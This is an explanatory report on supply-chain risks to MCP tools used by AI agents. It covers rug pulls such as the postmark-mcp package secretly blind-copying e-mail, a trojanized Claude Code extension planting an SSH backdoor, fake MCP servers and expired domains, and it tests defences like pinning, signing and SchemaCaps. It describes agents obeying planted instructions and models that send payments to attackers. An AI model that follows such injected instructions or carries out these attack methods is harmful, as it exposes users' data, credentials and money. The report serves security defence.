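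The 12 out of 12 result shows that this failure can occur in a widely used product with a current model, even when the server announces the change. It does not estimate how often the failure happens, because the researchers built the tool for this test and controlled the timing. Showing the user the arguments before approval would not have helped much, because the call had no arguments.

Instructing the model helped only to a limited extent. In a further test, Kim and Kang prompted models to write out safe values instead of relying on defaults. The models did so, but nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose definition the model had read. In eight trials, asking a model to reread the schema never made the client fetch a new copy. Kim and Kang instead propose formation-consistent dispatch, which relies on software that keeps track of which release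 each call was written for.

### Dependencies, rankings and owners

A tool's behaviour can change even when its supplier hasn't edited its code, because the tool may rely on outside software that changes. For example, a payment tool might use an outside library to convert dollars into euros. If a new release of the library rounds differently, the payment tool will produce different amounts.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. They had pinned the versions, meaning they recorded the version they had accepted and allowed no other. Even so, 7 of the 59 tools gave responses that differed from the recorded ones. Three of the seven changed after a reinstallation of the same versions. Reinstalling a program can bring in newer copies of unpinned libraries that it depends on, so newer libraries are a plausible cause of those three changes, though not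 the only possible one.

Seven of 59 is about 12%, and the group of servers was small. A different response isn't necessarily harmful, since it may simply reflect live data. The tests could also miss changes that don't show in a tool's responses, such as a handler that starts copying users' data to an outsider. Pinning a version evidently doesn't guarantee that a tool will keep giving the same responses or having the same effects.

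A search tool can change how it ranks results while still returning them in the same format. *Tool Behavior Drift*, a post on the practitioner blog tianpan.co, gives the hypothetical example of a search service that begins to favour recent pages over relevant ones. An agent that relies on the first result would then rely on a different page. This would affect security as well as quality. Dong and colleagues found that one fake page among the results was often enough to mislead an agent, and a rule that favours new pages would make it easier for a newly published fake to appear in the results.

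In another of the blog's examples, a tool that creates items starts sending a notification e-mail by default. The tool still creates what the agent asked for and returns the same kind of reply, so the only sign of the change might be that someone receives an unexpected e-mail.

A tool can also change owners. A buyer who takes over a server may keep its name, its users and the trust they placed in the previous owner. Evidence on how often this happens is thin, partly because the public MCP registry, a directory where clients look up servers by name, has no place for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in its 72,606 version records, which covered 21,643 servers. A person comparing two versions there cannot see whether a tool's schema changed, let alone its handler.

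Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. The protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. A change of host is the closest indicator of a new owner in the data, but it is a rough one, because the same supplier may have changed hosting companies and a new owner may keep the old host.

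Kraishan's larger figure, that 40.6% of these servers changed silently, includes servers whose suppliers only reworded a description. Servers that changed silently had roughly three times the odds of a serious security finding. However, an automated scanner produced these findings, and when Kraishan checked a sample by hand, only 56% were real. Active projects might also have more code to flag and more frequent updates, so the association doesn't show that silent changes make a server less safe.

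### Behaviour that depends on the caller

Many tools should treat callers differently. A request to list invoices should return only the invoices of the company making the request. The caller is therefore a normal input to the effect function, and a test from one account may show little about what another account would get.

A tool's behaviour can also depend on the caller's location, which is harder to notice. In another of tianpan.co's illustrations, a calendar service starts rounding meeting times to the nearest quarter hour, but only in its European region. A developer testing from the United States would see no change, while an agent in Europe that asked for 14:07 would get 14:00.

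A supplier can also use such differences to hide a change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that a company providing a language model could recognise monitoring requests and answer only those consistently. They report no case of this, and think it would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the company's reputation if discovered. A malicious tool could similarly recognise a security reviewer's requests, which may look different from a customer's, and behave consistently only for those.

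### A new model behind an AI-powered tool

Some tools use a language model of their own, for example to summarise a contract or decide whether an invoice looks fraudulent. The tool's supplier often rents the model from another company through an endpoint, an address that accepts text and returns the model's reply. If that company changes the model, the tool's output can change even though its code and API stay the same.

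Researchers studied such changes before the current generation of agents. In 2022, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested. Their 2023 paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, compared versions of ChatGPT on several sets of test questions. As Chauvin and colleagues note, those versions were openly different. The study is therefore relevant to a tool whose supplier moves to a new version, but it doesn't show that a model changed secretly under a fixed name.

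Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints from ten providers. They checked the endpoints hourly for periods within a span of more than four months. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these endpoints return some of those probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" each time and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent sets of 24 readings and flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range.

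The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 for each endpoint-year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The company hosting such a model can alter it or the software that runs it, even though the original files don't change, so these models may be less stable than users expect. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

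The method can't identify what changed. In at least one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded text differed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

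*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) provides better confirmation. The researchers used prompts for which two or more first words are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model tends to alter which word it produces. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog directly corroborates one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model.

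Eight changes in that period would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The two studies used different endpoints and methods, so the higher rate isn't evidence that silent changes are becoming more common. The Together AI case also shows that a change can be public and still go unnoticed. A tool supplier could have read about the new model in the changelog, but the supplier's customers would have had little reason to look there.

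A tool's behaviour can change even when the model behind it stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They also cite three incidents that year in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X received a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the third. In terms of the effect function, these were changes of configuration.

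The model can also change at a gateway, a service through which many developers reach several companies' models at one address. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes between gateways that replace a model for all requests and those that send only some requests to a weaker substitute. Either can result from a mistake, cost-cutting or deliberate misrepresentation. Partial replacement is harder to notice because a few test requests may all reach the right model.

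*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread model substitution among the unofficial "shadow" services it audited. One sold access to GPT-5, but its replies matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. Such matching infers a model's identity from its output and can be wrong. The audited services are also a poor guide to what established providers do.

These studies tested model endpoints, not the tools that suppliers build on them, so they can't show how often a tool's decisions change when an endpoint does. Such a change could make a tool less secure as well as lower its quality. In Louck's payment experiment, some models sent the money to the attacker in every trial and others never did. If a supplier unknowingly received a model from the first group in place of one from the second, its tool would become much easier for strangers to manipulate, though the supplier could honestly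 tell customers that it had not changed anything.

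## How have trusted tools turned harmful in practice?

Most of the changes in the previous section were honest updates, faults or cost-cutting, but attackers have also made tools harmful on purpose. The first known case involving an MCP server, in September 2025, took one line of code.

### One extra recipient

Postmark sends e-mail for other companies' software. Its official MCP server, whose code is on GitHub, lets agents send mail through a Postmark account. On 15 September 2025, a developer using the name "phanpak" uploaded a copy to the package registry npm under the server's own name, postmark-mcp. According to The Hacker News, phanpak also maintained 31 other packages. Koi, the security firm that exposed the package, found that the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, so looking up the author would have reassured most people.

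Koi counts fifteen versions that worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line that blind-copied every outgoing e-mail to an address on a domain that Koi linked to the developer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a customer an invoice. The agent correctly fills in the customer's address, the subject and the text, and the user approves the call. The handler then adds the extra recipient as a blind copy, which the customer can't see. Postmark delivers the invoice, and the handler accurately reports that it sent the message. Koi reports that the code adding this recipient was the only change in 1.0.16, so software that compared the tool's description and schema with the approved ones would have found no difference.

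Standard package checks didn't help much. secure.software's *postmark-mcp*, a scan of the later version 1.0.18, lists no licence problems, exposed secrets or known vulnerabilities. Vulnerability scans check for known mistakes, and the line that added the extra recipient was deliberate. The scan does label the package as malware, but human analysts added that label after the theft had begun. Koi tells users to check their logs of sent mail, where the extra recipient would have shown up.

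By The Hacker News' dates, postmark-mcp was clean for about two days, although the case is usually described as a betrayal of long-standing trust and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful. Users can hardly have learned to trust the package in two days, so much of their trust probably came from Postmark's name. Anyone who first installed it after 17 September never had a clean version. Only people who installed it earlier and then updated experienced a rug pull.

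The extent of the harm is also less certain than the headlines suggested. The only firm number is 1,643 total downloads, which includes the clean versions. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails were stolen a day by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that these represented 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 e-mails a day. Koi calls this a guess and gives no evidence for the 20%. One organisation can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. Neither Koi nor Postmark has said how many e-mails were actually taken.

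Koi contacted the developer and got no reply, but the package then disappeared from npm. Its removal did not affect copies already installed, which could go on forwarding mail. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious and vulnerable packages, also dates the change to version 1.0.16. OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after that release.

Postmark stated that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own services were unaffected. It had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and it advises people to ignore any package that its documentation doesn't list. Checking the documentation would have shown that this package was fake from the first day, but it would not catch a harmful change made by the real supplier or by someone who had broken into its systems.

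### The tampered Claude Code extension

Claude Code is available as an extension for code editors, including Cursor. In October 2026, an attacker replaced the copy that Cursor's marketplace was delivering, so users who had chosen the real product received malicious code. The extension is part of the client rather than a tool that the agent calls, so the attacker's code could run without a tool call.

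The break-in started at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the attacker obtained a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which opened a store of old coding-agent sessions kept for training models. A few of these sessions still contained passwords or keys. With those, the attacker got into business software that Cursor used, and then found a credential for the cache that holds extensions ready for delivery.

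Cursor says the malware was never on Open VSX, the public registry from which its marketplace takes extensions. A reviewer who inspected Anthropic's release or the Open VSX copy would therefore have found clean code. Anthropic had changed nothing, but users still received the malware from their usual marketplace under the extension's usual name.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes how an attacker put 66 lines in front of an extension's genuine code and left the rest intact. The editor ran those lines as soon as it loaded the extension, even if the user never sent Claude a message. They added the attacker's key to those accepted for login, tried to switch on remote login, and opened a connection to the attacker's server. They also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names (but not the values) of settings that looked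 likely to hold secrets. The added code suppressed nearly all its errors, and the extension then loaded as normal.

The backdoor was probably useless on most machines, because switching on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacks. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, also found a bug in the Mac version. The script checked whether remote login was off, but when the check was refused, it carried on as if remote login were on. Cursor's *Security notice* says that the attacker could not have logged in where the script failed to turn on remote login, but Hall points out that a Mac was still open to the attacker if its owner had already turned it on. Removing the extension didn't close the backdoor, because the malicious code had installed separate scripts that kept running.

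The tampered copies were available for roughly 11 hours on 29 October, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day, though fewer may have received the malicious code. Cursor hasn't said whether the attacker logged in to any of their machines. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes OpenSourceMalware's co-founder Jenn Gile as warning that anyone with automatic updates switched on could have received the malicious code.

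It is unclear who first noticed the attack. Hall writes that the security company Phorion detected the backdoor, while OpenSourceMalware credits a tip from Dean Hardcastle, who saw the attack as it happened. Cursor says its own monitoring caught the wider intrusion before the tampering, which suggests the company was already cancelling stolen credentials when the attacker used one it hadn't yet cancelled.

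The first reports were also wrong about where the malware came from. OpenSourceMalware announced that the malicious version was on Open VSX, though its post cautioned that the origin of the copy was not established. Cursor later contradicted the claim about Open VSX.

A faster response can greatly limit how many people this kind of attack affects. On 18 May 2026, attackers published a tampered version of Nx Console, another editor extension, which had more than 2.2 million installations. VentureBeat reports that the tampered version stole credentials for GitHub, Amazon's cloud and other services, and searched for Claude Code's configuration files. The Nx team removed it within 11 minutes. Most users would not have opened a project in that time, but anyone who did ran the malicious code.

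### Servers that were never safe

In late November 2026, the application-security firm Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub. They were disguised as helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster that could check how many points a trader had earned towards token giveaways. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to copy one from GitHub and connect it to an agent. The server started a hidden task as soon as the agent launched it. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched its main malware after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool. One part of the malware stole data, and another replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of the attackers'.

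An approval prompt for tool calls could not have prevented this. Comparing the servers with the version the user first accepted could not have either, since that version was already malicious. A careful review of the code could have kept users from installing these servers. For postmark-mcp, a careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong except that Postmark hadn't published it.

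The attackers had tried to influence that first decision. Apiiro tried 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories it measured, 1,222 looked mass-produced. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. The attackers had faked both popularity and recent activity, which developers often treat as rough signs of a healthy project.

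The operation's 23 crypto addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 live repositories in the operation, including trading bots and wallet tools, so the two MCP servers may have brought in only a small part of the money. The total may also differ from what victims lost, and Apiiro did not say how many victims there were.

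Attackers have also published malicious imitations of genuine servers. Straiker describes attackers who added malware to a copy of a genuine server for the Oura health ring and got the copy listed beside legitimate servers on the directory MCP Market. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package that imitated the official server for the Postgres database and, when installed, sent out information about the computer.

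Island confirmed roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a single campaign, some posing as MCP servers. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up repositories from the campaign without being given a link. An agent asked to find a tool may therefore recommend a fake one.

### When an address gets a new owner

Marketplaces could catch some of these fakes before listing them. OX Security, which sells software-security products, examined 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers from five registries and reported in October 2026 that it had found "no guardrails and no review". *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the firm's article in The Hacker News, contrasts this with Google, which was already scanning Android apps for malware in 2012.

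Some MCP marketplaces do review the servers they list, but most of those OX Security tested did not stop a malicious one. Nine of 11 accepted it, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Even a good review offers limited protection with remote servers, which run on the supplier's machines. OX notes that the code running there can be entirely different from the code in the public repository, so a reviewer may approve code that no customer ever uses.

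The 15,465 listings led to 5,095 different hostnames, the names that appear in web addresses. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Six belonged to expired domains, which anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

Whoever rents a domain name, usually by the year, decides which machine it leads to. An agent's client stores the server's address, such as `tools.example.com`, and looks up the machine behind it when it connects. If the supplier goes out of business and stops paying for the name, it eventually becomes available again, and a stranger can register it and point it at another machine.

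The client then sends its requests to the stranger's server, perhaps with the access token it used for the old supplier. The connection still appears secure because its certificate normally proves only control of the domain, which the stranger now has. If the stranger has a record of the old tool definitions and copies them, the agent sees the same API as before.

OX doesn't report that anyone had taken over the six domains, and they may have few users left, since people tend to remove servers that have stopped responding. Most of the 117 dead names may not be available for strangers to register, because a name can stop working while its owner keeps paying for the domain. But the survey could also have missed the worst cases. If a malicious buyer had already registered an expired domain and put a working server on it, it would look like any other working entry in the data.

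Polyfill.io supplied a small piece of code that helped old browsers display modern websites, and more than 100,000 sites loaded it directly from that domain. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain. In June the security firm Sansec reported that the code now sent some mobile visitors to scam and betting sites. The site owners had not changed their own pages. The malicious part ran only on certain devices at certain hours and stayed inactive when it detected a site's administrator, so administrators were unlikely to notice it. The domain was sold rather than abandoned, which shows that a service can change hands even when its domain registration never lapses.

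### How common is this?

| Case | Kind of evidence | Did users have a safe version first? |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Confirmed attack | Some did, for about two days |
| Nx Console extension, May 2026 | Confirmed attack | Yes |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Confirmed attack | Yes, unless they first installed it that day |
| Fake Oura and crypto-exchange servers, 2026 | Confirmed attacks | No |
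| Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, April 2025 | Demonstration | Yes, until the server's second start |
| MCPoison, in which Cursor ran a changed server configuration under an old approval, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes |
| OX's malicious test server | Demonstration | No |
| Six expired MCP domains, October 2026 | A weakness, with no reported takeover | Unknown |

Among the confirmed attacks, postmark-mcp is the only MCP server that its own publisher made malicious. The other two trusted products were editor extensions that outsiders had tampered with. Fakes seem much more common than rug pulls, perhaps because publishing a fake is quicker than running an honest tool until people depend on it. Even postmark-mcp's publisher waited only two days before making the tool malicious.

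Dividing one rug pull, postmark-mcp, by the 21,643 servers that Kraishan found in the public registry doesn't give a reliable estimate of the risk. Postmark-mcp was a package on npm, and the registry isn't a list of servers that anyone has checked. A count of servers also doesn't show how many people use each one. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, noted that there had been little systematic study of the subject.

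Automated scans produce much larger numbers, but these are not counts of trusted tools that turned harmful. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, flagged 1,408 MCP-related repositories as potentially problematic. The warning signs included programs that update themselves and set-ups that always fetch the latest version, which careless but honest developers also write. The 7,600 repositories Island reported are confirmed as malicious, but they come from one campaign and many have nothing to do with MCP, so the count reflects that campaign's output more than the risk of a typical server.

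Most of the known cases also come from reports by companies that sell protection against them. These companies have a reason to publicise frightening cases and to estimate high when the harm is unknown, as Koi did. Their findings can still be accurate, and OSV's record and Postmark's statement both support Koi's main claim.

Undercounting may be the larger error. Koi could find the extra line because npm distributes a package's code to everyone who installs it, so the firm could examine each new version. If the developer had run postmark-mcp as a remote server, Koi would have had no package to examine, and the change would have been visible mainly in customers' own mail logs. A thief who copied only messages containing the word "password" would have left far fewer traces in those logs. The small number of known rug pulls among remote servers is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

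## What do pinning, signing and renewed approval catch, and what do they miss?

An approval protects the user only against changes to what the client recorded at the time. The code editor Cursor used to record only a name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe the resulting flaw, which they call MCPoison, in *CVE-2025-54136*.

Cursor reads a project's MCP settings from a file in the project's folder. Each entry gives a server's name, the command that starts it and that command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, then trusted any entry with the same name. An attacker who could write to a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. The new command would run on the colleague's machine without a prompt, and again every time the colleague opened the project.

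The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a new version on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but in the researchers' tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new prompt.

Cursor had gone from recording a name to recording the whole entry. But the entry only tells Cursor what to start. If it names a script or a package, someone can edit the script or publish a new release and leave the entry as it was. Other controls record more than this, and each still leaves something out:

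| What the client or operator records | Changes it catches | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A server's or tool's name | A different name | Everything else |
| The tool description | New wording for the model to read | New arguments and new code |
| The input schema | New, altered or missing arguments | New wording and new code |
| A signed definition | Any change to the definition, or a definition from the wrong supplier | New code behind the same definition |
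| A package's version | A new release of that package | New releases of the libraries it uses |
| Hashes of the package and all its libraries | Any change to the installed files | Changes to configuration, data and outside services |
| The handler's program and configuration, checked at each call | A call that reaches a different handler | Harm the approved handler already does, and changes to outside services |

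### What MCP requires when a tool changes

Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server that supports change notices should send one when its list of tools changes, but isn't required to. Only clients that have opened a subscription for these notices receive them. The notice doesn't identify the tool or the change, so the client has to fetch the list again.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), every list also comes with a freshness time, such as five minutes, during which the client can keep using its copy. This is only a hint, because the server may change its tools sooner. A change notice makes the copy out of date immediately, but if the client then can't reach the server, it may keep using that copy.

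These rules help a client keep its tool list current, but they don't require it to compare a new definition with the one the user approved, or to ask the user to approve it again. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the same advice about human approval whether or not a tool has changed.

A tool's definition has no field for a version number or a hash, so a client that wants to make the comparison has to keep its own records. One proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note for a product that manages MCP servers, lists the proposal as still open on 1 May, and the July specification doesn't include such a field.

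A supplier who rewrites a tool's description as an attack has little reason to send a notice. Even an honest supplier has nothing to announce when only the handler changes, because the list of tools stays the same.

### Signed definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. It would work like this:

1. The supplier writes a definition that includes the tool's description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it with a private key.
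2. The client checks the signature with the supplier's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
3. The client compares the definition with the one the user last approved. It asks the user again if the version is new, or if the version number is the same but the content has changed. If the version is older than the approved one, the client's own policy decides whether to allow it.
4. After an approval, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.

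This would have caught the changed description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. It could also have exposed postmark-mcp on its first day, because the developer who copied Postmark's server could not have signed the copy with Postmark's key. But the client would have needed to know that the tool should come from Postmark and which key was Postmark's. Bhatt and colleagues suggest distributing keys with the client or through a trusted registry, and they list key management among the proposal's main difficulties.

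A valid signature proves who supplied a definition and that nobody has altered it since. A dishonest supplier can sign too.

The proposal doesn't fully prevent the rug pull it uses as an example. A user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which requests permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the supplier changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool still reports its version as 1.0. If the supplier doesn't change the tool's definition, the signature and hash remain valid, and nothing triggers a new approval request.

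Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by including in the definition a hash of the service's API contract, the document that lists the requests it accepts. They argue that this makes changes behind the tool visible, but the hash changes only when the contract does, and code can start uploading files while accepting the same requests. Enforcing the permissions would be more useful here, because an operating system that limited the tool to the internet and the desktop picture would stop it from opening the documents.

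Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype, but they based their security analysis on its design and didn't measure how many attacks it stops. Signing has not become part of MCP. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a separate signing layer in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. Sharif revised it in August, and it is still a draft.

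Products that promise to detect rug pulls may use the term narrowly. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and their tools, defines a rug pull as a silent change to a tool's description or schema. The software raises an alert when the schema differs from a stored copy. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, also counts backdoored code behind the same interface, malicious updates to the server's libraries and a redirected address. Comparing tool definitions would miss all three if the supplier left the tool's definition unchanged.

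### A compatible update can give the agent more power

Asking for approval of every change to a tool's definition is safe but tiresome, since most changes are harmless. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why backward compatibility, meaning that every call that worked before still works, is a poor test for deciding which updates can skip approval.

Their example comes from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but the agent could now choose the interpreter. Suppose the user had written a rule for one interpreter, limiting which commands the agent could run.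 Another interpreter may treat the same command text differently.

The difference between compatibility and authority can be stated exactly. Let [*S*] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [*S*′] the set that the new one accepts. The update is backward compatible if

[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′]

Now let *K* be the arguments that carry authority, and let π*ₖ*[*S*] be all the combinations of values those arguments can take in accepted calls. The update gives the agent no new authority if

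π*ₖ*[*S*′] ⊆ π*ₖ*[*S*]

An update is compatible if the new schema allows everything the old one did, and it passes the authority test if the new schema allows nothing more. Before the update, `shell` could only be omitted. Afterwards it could also be any text, so the update is compatible but fails the authority test.

An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how the action runs. A limit on the number of search results, for example, normally carries none. Ameur and colleagues tried to identify arguments that carry authority from their names, but a quarter of the arguments their software flagged carried none, and it missed at least 40% of the ones that did carry authority. SchemaCaps therefore treats every argument as carrying authority by default. If an update allows a new value for any argument, the client suspends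 the tool until the user decides. If an update only removes options, the client accepts it without asking the user, even if some old calls stop working.

Web browsers have long had a similar rule that disables an extension when an update adds a permission. But browser permissions come from a fixed list, whereas MCP tool developers invent their own arguments.

### How often each rule would ask

Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 MCP servers to see how much each rule would bother people. The 604 releases were published between January 2025 and September 2026. The input schemas of existing tools changed 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those allowed at least one new value.

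| When the client asks the user again | Questions about existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| When the schema allows something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| When old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |

Under every rule, the client would also have asked about 907 newly added tools.

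The figure of 412 widenings overstates the risk, because the default counts every argument, whether or not it carries authority. When the researchers judged the arguments by hand, they found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument that did. These were concentrated in a few servers, including one for automating mobile phones that added two file-path arguments to each of 37 tools. The name-based software flagged no such changes in the sample's official reference servers. The pilot shows that such updates happen on popular servers, but it can't give a rate for MCP as a whole.

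SchemaCaps would have caught all 412 with only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule. It produces fewer questions than full pinning partly because it ignores changes to a tool's description or title alone, which account for 807 of full pinning's 2,004 questions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the new description was the attack. A client that used SchemaCaps would therefore need another check for changed wording, which would bring back some of those questions.

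Schema comparison is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 of 330 generated changes that gave the agent more authority. Most of those 27 removed a required argument or one with a stated default, which leaves the server to choose the value. The corrected version accepted none.

**No rule tested blocked the attack when the server's behaviour changed but its schema stayed the same.** Ameur and colleagues made a series of changes to a test server that sends reports, using a scripted agent that always obeyed a planted instruction. Pinning and the default form of SchemaCaps blocked every attack that relied on a change to the schema. When the researchers kept the schema and changed only what the server did, the attack succeeded under pinning, the compatibility rule and all three versions of SchemaCaps. A better method of comparing schemas wouldn't have helped,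 because the two schemas were identical.

Their mathematical proof has the same limit. It shows that the authority visible in the schema can't grow over a series of silently accepted updates. This result applies to the tool's real effects only under the assumption that the server never does more than the arguments permit.

### What clients do when a tool changes

As of 30 September 2026, few clients checked even the schema. Ameur and colleagues built a server that changed its file-reading tool during a session. The changed tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained a parameter for an external web address. They tested three families of developer software and one security scanner against this server, read the source code of Microsoft's editor VS Code, and relied on documentation for Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

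Neither observation nor documentation showed any of the eight products asking for a new approval, though the documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor was inconclusive. The official MCP SDKs for TypeScript and Python accepted the new definition and sent a call that only the new schema allowed. Vercel's AI SDK did the same unless the developer had turned on an optional check for changed tools. VS Code identifies a tool by its name, so an approval remains valid after any change to the schema. The scanner mcp-scan recorded a hash of only the description and gave no warning. A later version dropped that check.

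The mistake behind MCPoison was still common for the tools that servers provide, more than a year after Cursor had fixed it for server entries. A remote server can change its tools without changing the entry that the user approved.

Many clients have no approval step to renew. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source clients and developer kits and found that 32 let an ordinary MCP call through without approval by default. These were 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 kits. The kits' makers generally expect application developers to add the step, and several provide an option for it that is off by default.

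Some tools ask the user for confirmation themselves, by sending a question through the client. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that do this by default before a destructive action, but 130 of them can still run without a human answer when the client can't display the question. One server skips its confirmation by default because, according to its makers, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

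Asking for approval by default would close most of this gap. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. The tools in the remaining pairs are wrongly given one of those labels, so they would be exempt.

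The drawback is many more unnecessary questions. The researchers' software wrongly flagged some tools as destructive, and users of the applications would be asked about these in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the habit of accepting requests without reading them "approval fatigue", and Claude Code's 97% approval rate suggests that the habit is easy to acquire.

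Users probably rubber-stamp renewed approvals too. Ameur and colleagues expect that even 645 questions in 21 months would lead to rubber-stamping, though they didn't test this on users. A person who approved the first version of a tool without reading its schema is unlikely to study what changed in the fifth.

### Calls that are already waiting

Renewed approval protects calls the agent has not yet written, but it may not protect a call that is already pending. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the twelve pending calls ran on a handler installed after the model had written them. Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, allows a pending call to run only on handlers that were authorised when the model wrote it.

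When the model writes a call, trusted software saves the arguments, the definition the model had read, and the identity of the program and configuration behind that definition. It can also save one successor, a different release that someone has already found safe for this call. A gateway sends the call to the original handler if it is still available. The gateway may use the successor only after the original has shut down and finished its outstanding work. Just before the call takes effect, a last check confirms that the program and configuration match the saved record.

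If *A*₀ is the set of handlers saved with the call, and *A*(*t*) is the set still allowed at time *t*, the rule is

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) ⊆ *A*₀ whenever *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁

An operator can withdraw a handler while a call is waiting but can't add one. Kim and Kang tested this with a newer release of GitHub's server that was safe for the call. The call ran in all three trials when the gateway had saved the release's certificate with it. When the certificate arrived after the model had written the call, it was refused in all three trials, and the model had to write a new call.

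A new version of a tool can be safe for some calls and unsafe for others. The default that changed between GitHub's 1.3 and 1.4 releases matters only when the caller leaves out `private`, so a call that asks for a private repository is safe on both. To tell such calls apart, a person first reviews the relevant part of the handler's code and writes a profile of the effects it can have. Software then works out the effects of a particular call and checks that they are within what the user approved.

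Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies, using two calls written for release 1.4. One set `private` to true and the other left it out. They held each call three times, retired release 1.4 and left 1.3 as the only handler.

| Policy | Calls that set `private: true` | Calls that left it out | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to 1.4 | None of 3 ran | None of 3 ran | 6 |
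| Refuse release 1.3 for every call | None of 3 ran | None of 3 ran | 6 |
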